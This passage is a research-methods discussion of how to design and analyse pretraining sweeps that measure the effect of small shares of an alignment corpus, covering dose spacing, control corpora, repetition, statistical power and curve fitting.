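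The scheme also sorts the sources by how much text is available and gives the smallest one whatever share remains after the others are chosen. A corpus of 50 million tokens could make up at most 0.05 percent of a 100-billion-token run, and its shares would depend on what the other sources left over instead of following a planned series. A researcher who borrows the scheme for an alignment corpus should therefore choose that corpus's shares first.

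Designs from the statistical theory of optimal design are even less suitable for a rare source. *LinMix* notes that if the loss is linear in the shares, the most precise design puts equal numbers of runs at the corners of the simplex, where each model trains on a single source. This sweep includes no small doses. It is the best design only if the loss is linear, and it can't reveal whether that assumption is wrong. The optimal designs of Mao and Du also assume that researchers can sample any point of the simplex, but a small corpus can fill a large share only through heavy repetition.

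*Olmix* contains the most detailed tests of sweep design. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues divided a web collection into 24 topics, trained proxy models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, and used the results to choose mixtures for models of 1 billion parameters. They scored the larger models in bits per byte, where lower is better.

Their rule of at least three runs per source, plus three more, comes from sweeps over 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. Fitting an exponential law takes at least one more model than there are topics, and they trained one to five times that minimum for each number of topics. The results followed the same curve every time and hardly improved beyond three times the minimum.

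They also tested where to centre the random mixtures:

| Centre of the sweep | Score of the 1B model | Correlation between predicted and actual results |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| A good mixture from an earlier sweep | 0.763 | 0.835 |
| A deliberately bad mixture | 0.797 | 0.661 |

The correlations come from new mixtures near the promising ones. Predictions for these mixtures were more accurate when the sweep included runs nearby, which is a reason to include runs below 1 percent when predicting effects in that range.

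Their comparison of sparse sweeps, which leave some sources out of some runs, with dense sweeps, which include every source in every run, is less helpful here because measuring a rare source requires both runs without it, as in a sparse sweep, and runs with small shares of it, as in a dense sweep. Even combining the two sweeps would give only a few small shares, placed at random.

The number of runs also affected which formula performed best. With 25 runs over the 24 topics, BiMix gave the highest correlation on new mixtures. The exponential law was best from 75 runs onwards and reached a correlation of 0.80 at 118, while decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well. A researcher with about 25 runs should therefore not choose a formula based on a comparison that used hundreds.

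### Fix the background and vary one share

When only the alignment corpus's share varies, the researcher can treat the whole background mix as a single source. If the background is 70 percent web text and 30 percent code, every run keeps that ratio as the alignment corpus replaces some of both.

Chen and colleagues use the same method, which they call mixture reuse, to reduce computation when a developer adds new data. They simulated five updates to a training collection that ended with 64 sources. Recomputing the whole mixture after each update took 832 proxy runs and improved the final score by 12.2 percent over natural proportions, while freezing the ratios of the unaffected sources took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6 percent.

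They also derived a limit on how far the best background shifts when a new source arrives:

shift in the best background ≤ C × κ × (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the total share of the old sources in the new best mixture, so 1 − ρ is the share of the new source. The coupling κ is large when old and new sources affect the same tasks, and C is a constant. For a source with a best share of 1 percent, 1 − ρ is 0.01, so a mixture with a frozen background should perform nearly as well as the best one. But the proof assumes that the exponential law holds exactly, which is doubtful for shares near zero, and C is unknown for an alignment corpus.

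Keeping the background sources in fixed proportions also prevents changes in the ratio of web text to code from hiding a small effect. A report of the results should state what the corpus replaced, for example "1 percent alignment text in place of web text and code, 70 to 30".

The researcher can fix the number of alignment documents in each run and space them evenly through training, so that random sampling doesn't change their actual share.

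### Space the doses evenly on a logarithmic scale

Doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a constant multiple of the one before. With a factor of about three, six doses up to 10 percent are 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 percent. The researcher doesn't know in advance whether the curve bends at 0.05 or 5 percent, and this spacing puts a dose within a factor of two of any point in the range. Six doses in equal steps up to 10 percent would start at 1.7 percent, leaving shares below 1 percent untested.

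The zero-share run should be repeated more times than the run at any single dose because every estimated effect uses it. An error in the average loss at zero makes all the doses look better, or all look worse, which a reader could mistake for a real effect.

Runs at 3 and 10 percent are useful even if the developer would never train on that much alignment text. They show how the curve flattens, which constrains the fitted formula at high shares, and whether the corpus has any effect at all. If the loss doesn't change at 0.3 percent, the corpus may be useless or the share may be too small, and only a run at a higher share can distinguish the two.

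An experiment with limited data in *Olmix* gives some support for including mixtures in the sweep that the developer could not use in the final run. Chen and colleagues wanted a final mixture that used no text more than four times. This limits a source's share to 4N/R, where N is its unique tokens and R is the length of the final run. The table shows the results of applying the limit to the sweep, to the final choice of mixture, or to both.

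| Where the limit applied | Most repetitions in the chosen mixture | Score of the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Final choice only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

The best result came from a sweep that ignored the limit, probably because it covered more of the simplex. But short proxy runs on a large web collection hardly repeat any text, while a high dose of a small alignment corpus can repeat it many times even in a proxy run.

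### Decide what happens to repetition

Suppose the corpus has 500 million tokens, the target run has 300 billion and each proxy run has 3 billion. The target run makes 6 passes at a share of 1 percent, while a proxy run with the whole corpus covers only 6 percent of it. The researcher can adjust this by using a random part of the corpus, and there are two ways to choose its size:

| Share | Passes in a proxy run, whole corpus | Passes with 5 million tokens of the corpus | Unique tokens needed for 6 passes |
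|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.002 | 0.18 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.6 | 500,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.018 | 1.8 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 0.06 | 6 | 5 million |
| 3% | 0.18 | 18 | 15 million |
| 10% | 0.6 | 60 | 50 million |

In the third column, the corpus shrinks by the same factor as the training run, so each dose repeats the corpus as many times as it would in the target run. This design suits a developer who has a fixed corpus and wants to know what share of training to give it. At 10 percent, the model makes 60 passes over the corpus, so the loss may rise from overfitting, and none of the smooth formulas will fit the high end of the curve.

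In the last column, the amount of unique text grows with the dose and the number of passes stays the same. This sweep suits a developer who can generate more text and wants to know how much to generate. The two sweeps can give different curves for the same corpus, so the researcher should choose one before training and report the choice.

Repeated runs at the same dose should each use a different random subset of the corpus. Otherwise, the result could depend on one lucky selection of documents, and the variation between runs would not reveal it.

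### Add a control corpus

A control corpus is neutral text that resembles the alignment corpus in everything except its subject. In the study of compassion for animals, the control corpus was a set of documents on urban density. Such a corpus lets the researcher separate the effect of the content from the effect of adding any text of that kind.

If the alignment corpus is synthetic, the researcher can build the control by giving the language model that generated it the same templates with a different subject. The control should match the alignment corpus in document length, tone, format and number of distinct situations. It should also make up the same share of the training mixture, be repeated the same number of times and displace the same source.

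The control is especially important when the outcome is the loss on alignment documents. A language model that writes thousands of documents repeats certain phrases and structures, and a model trained on them can lower its loss by learning those patterns. For example, if the loss were 3.00 nats with neither corpus, 2.90 with 1 percent of the control and 2.80 with 1 percent of the alignment corpus, half of the apparent gain from the alignment corpus would come from style.

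The choice of held-out documents can create a similar problem. A corpus like that of Tice and colleagues has many documents for each question, so if a researcher held out documents at random, almost every one would closely resemble documents in the training data. Holding out all the documents for some questions is a better test of whether the model has learned something general.

### A plan with 24 runs

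The following plan uses 24 runs, with six at a share of zero and three at each of the six doses. Nine runs have shares above zero and below 1 percent. If the researcher instead sampled uniformly from all mixtures of five sources, the rare source's share would be below 1 percent in only about one of the 24 runs.

If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the difference between a dose and zero has a standard error of:

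0.005 × √(1/3 + 1/6) = 0.0035 nats

The plan has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.01 nats, at the usual 5 percent significance level. This is twice the seed noise, and the ratio is the same at other noise levels. With the published seed noise estimates of 0.0027 and 0.0082 nats, the plan could detect effects of about 0.005 and 0.016 nats.

Six zero-share runs are a reasonable number. With only three, the standard error would be 0.0041. With 12 zero-share runs and two at each dose, which also makes 24 runs, it would be 0.0038.

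The table shows the true gain at each dose for the four invented curves from earlier. The curves are almost identical at shares of 10 percent and above, but curve B has a lower loss than the others at zero.

| Share | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C | Curve D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.049 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.087 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| 0.3% | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
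| 1% | 0.231 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.037 |
| 3% | 0.342 | 0.043 | 0.345 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.487 | 0.125 | 0.486 | 0.486 |

The plan would probably detect an effect at every dose on curve A, at 0.1 percent and above on curve C, and at 1 percent and above on curves B and D. It would also distinguish the curves, since each pair differs by far more than 0.01 nats at one or more doses.

These figures apply to each dose tested on its own. A researcher who tests all six doses and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent needs a stricter criterion, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 0.012 nats.

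The same plan is much less sensitive to changes in behaviour. If seed noise is 3.5 percentage points, as the two runs by O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the plan could detect only changes of about 7 points or more. It would miss the 3.6-point change that a proportional effect implies for 0.1 percent of the corpus by Tice and colleagues.

### Choose the size and length of the runs

Ye and colleagues needed 3.5 hours on eight A100 chips to train a 70-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, and 21 hours to train a 410-million-parameter model. At those speeds, the 24 runs would take about 670 chip-hours at the smaller size and 4,000 at the larger. A single run by Tice and colleagues took 20,000 chip-hours on faster chips.

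The compute saved by using very small proxy models isn't worth the loss in accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared the ranking of mixtures in proxy models with the ranking in models of 1 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.73 for proxies of 1 million parameters and above 0.89 for proxies of 15 million or more. (They also found that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code is closer to 15 million parameters.) Even larger proxies don't preserve the full order. Ye and colleagues trained 20 mixtures at several model sizes, and the longest sequence that stayed in the same order had only 10.

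Both comparisons are between whole mixtures, which can differ by much more than the effect of a rare source. A researcher should therefore repeat at least the zero-share run and one or two doses in a larger model. This is also the only direct way to tell whether a threshold has moved.

### Test a few other backgrounds

The main plan uses one background, so it can't reveal whether the corpus would work differently with another. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, but a few well-chosen ones can show whether the problem is serious:

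| Extra runs | What they test | Standard error (nats) | Detectable difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 1% with the control corpus | Whether the content matters | 0.0041 | 0.011 |
| 3 at 1% with only code displaced | Whether the displaced source matters | 0.0041 | 0.011 |
| 3 at zero and 3 at 1%, with web text and code 50 to 50 | Whether the background changes the effect | 0.0054 | 0.015 |

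Each new background mix needs its own zero-share runs because changing the ratio can alter the loss even without alignment text. For each background, the researcher subtracts the loss at 1 percent from the loss at zero, then compares the two gains. This comparison uses four averages, so it is less precise than the other comparisons.

On curve A, where a 1 percent share lowers the loss by 0.231 nats, the test could detect a change of about 7 percent in the effect. On curve B, the effect is 0.015 nats, so the test could detect a change only if the new background roughly doubled the effect or removed it.

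The best part of the background to vary is the text that resembles the rare source. When Chen and colleagues added a collection of code to their web topics, the best share changed most for software development. For an alignment corpus, a candidate would be web text about AI, ethics or safety. If the corpus has the same effect in a background with much less of this text, the result is more likely to hold for other backgrounds.

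### Fit two formulas and hold out the lowest dose

The researcher should fit at least two formulas whose predictions differ near zero share, such as an exponential and the additive law with a free exponent. Both should start from the average measured at zero share, so that they predict the gain over the same baseline.

The runs at the lowest nonzero dose should be left out of the fit and used to test it, because this resembles the task of predicting the effect of a smaller share than any in the sweep. Suppose curve A is the truth and the researcher fits both formulas to the doses from 0.1 to 10 percent. At 0.03 percent, the additive law, which has the correct form, predicts a gain of 0.049 nats, while the best-fitting exponential predicts about 0.009. The three held-out runs measure the gain with a standard error of 0.0035, so they would clearly favour the additive law.

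The held-out runs would be much less useful on curve B or D, where the true gain at 0.03 percent is 0.0005 nats, so a formula could pass the test by predicting almost no gain. The researcher can then repeat the test, holding out the runs at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent in turn. If two formulas still pass, the researcher should report both predictions for the target share, because the data do not justify choosing one.

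Held-out runs are no longer a fair test of the fit if the researcher uses them to adjust it. Chen and colleagues found this problem in RegMix, which used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting its decision trees and to report their accuracy. After the test, the researcher can refit on all the runs, but the new fit's error on the lowest dose won't measure how well it predicts runs it hasn't seen.

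A third fit should allow for a threshold, a share below which the loss stays at its zero-share value and above which it falls. The researcher estimates the threshold along with the other constants. The nine runs at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 percent provide most of the evidence. Their average share is 0.14 percent, so their average gain should be 14 percent of the gain at 1 percent if the effect is proportional to the share, and zero if there is a threshold above 0.3 percent.

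With a seed noise of 0.005 nats, the plan has an 80 percent chance of telling these apart only if 1 percent of the corpus lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats or more. A curve can also start nearly flat without having a threshold, as curve D does below 0.3 percent. Only testing extra doses between 0.3 and 3 percent could show whether the loss bends sharply or gradually.

### Inverse and logarithmic terms

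Statisticians met a similar difficulty in experiments on recipes. They usually model the result with a polynomial, a weighted sum of the ingredients' shares that may also include products of two or more shares. A low-degree polynomial changes gently as a share approaches zero, but some real results change sharply. The Minitab statistics software guide *Models, the terms that they fit, and the type of blending* gives the example of lemonade, whose flavour rating changes drastically as the sweetener goes to zero.

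As a remedy, Draper and St. John proposed in 1977 adding inverse terms to the polynomial. For a share h, the added term is b/h, where b is a fitted constant. This term hardly changes when h is large and changes very fast when h is near zero. A logarithmic term, b ln h, is less extreme because each tenfold cut in h changes it by the same amount.

An inverse term usually grows too fast at small shares to model a loss. Fitting a constant plus b/h to curve A at shares of 1 and 10 percent gives a predicted loss of 5.33 nats at 0.1 percent, while the true value is 2.91. Fitting a constant plus b ln h gives 3.03, which is much closer but still above the true loss at zero share.

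Neither the inverse nor the logarithm of the share is finite at zero. Minitab therefore allows inverse terms only if every component has a minimum share above zero, which would exclude the six most important runs in the plan. Adding a small constant to the share before taking the inverse or the logarithm solves this, as in the D-CPT Law. The low-dose runs must then determine that constant. The plan has enough of them if the curve bends between about 0.03 and 10 percent, but not if it bends below the lowest dose.

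### What the plan costs

The biggest drawback of the plan for a rare source is that it gives no information about how to mix the other sources. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues recommend, 24 runs would be enough to choose a mixture of seven sources, but the 24 runs in this plan can't show whether the background should have more code. A developer who also needs to choose the background can do that first with an ordinary sweep and then freeze it. With that background counted as one source, the rule would require only nine runs to choose a share for the alignment corpus. The other 15 runs make the estimate of the curve near zero more reliable.

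A fixed plan can also waste runs. If the first results show no change below 1 percent and a steep fall at 3 percent, further repeats at 0.03 percent add little. Mao and Du suggest a sequential design, which uses early results to choose later runs. For a rare source, the researcher could first train three models at zero and one at each nonzero dose, then use the remaining 15 runs at the doses where the two fitted formulas' predictions differ most.

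Choosing doses after seeing the results can inflate the estimated effects. Suppose the corpus has no effect at any dose. Seed noise will still make one of the six doses look best, with an apparent gain that averages 0.0037 nats in the 24-run plan. If the researcher then adds runs only at that dose and averages them with the first ones, part of the false gain remains.

To prevent this, the researcher can write down the rule for placing new runs before training begins. If a dose is chosen because it looked promising, its effect should be estimated only from new runs with new seeds, compared with new zero-share runs. With three of each, the standard error would be 0.0041 nats, slightly larger than in the original plan, but the estimate would no longer be biased by selecting a dose whose earlier runs happened to turn out well.
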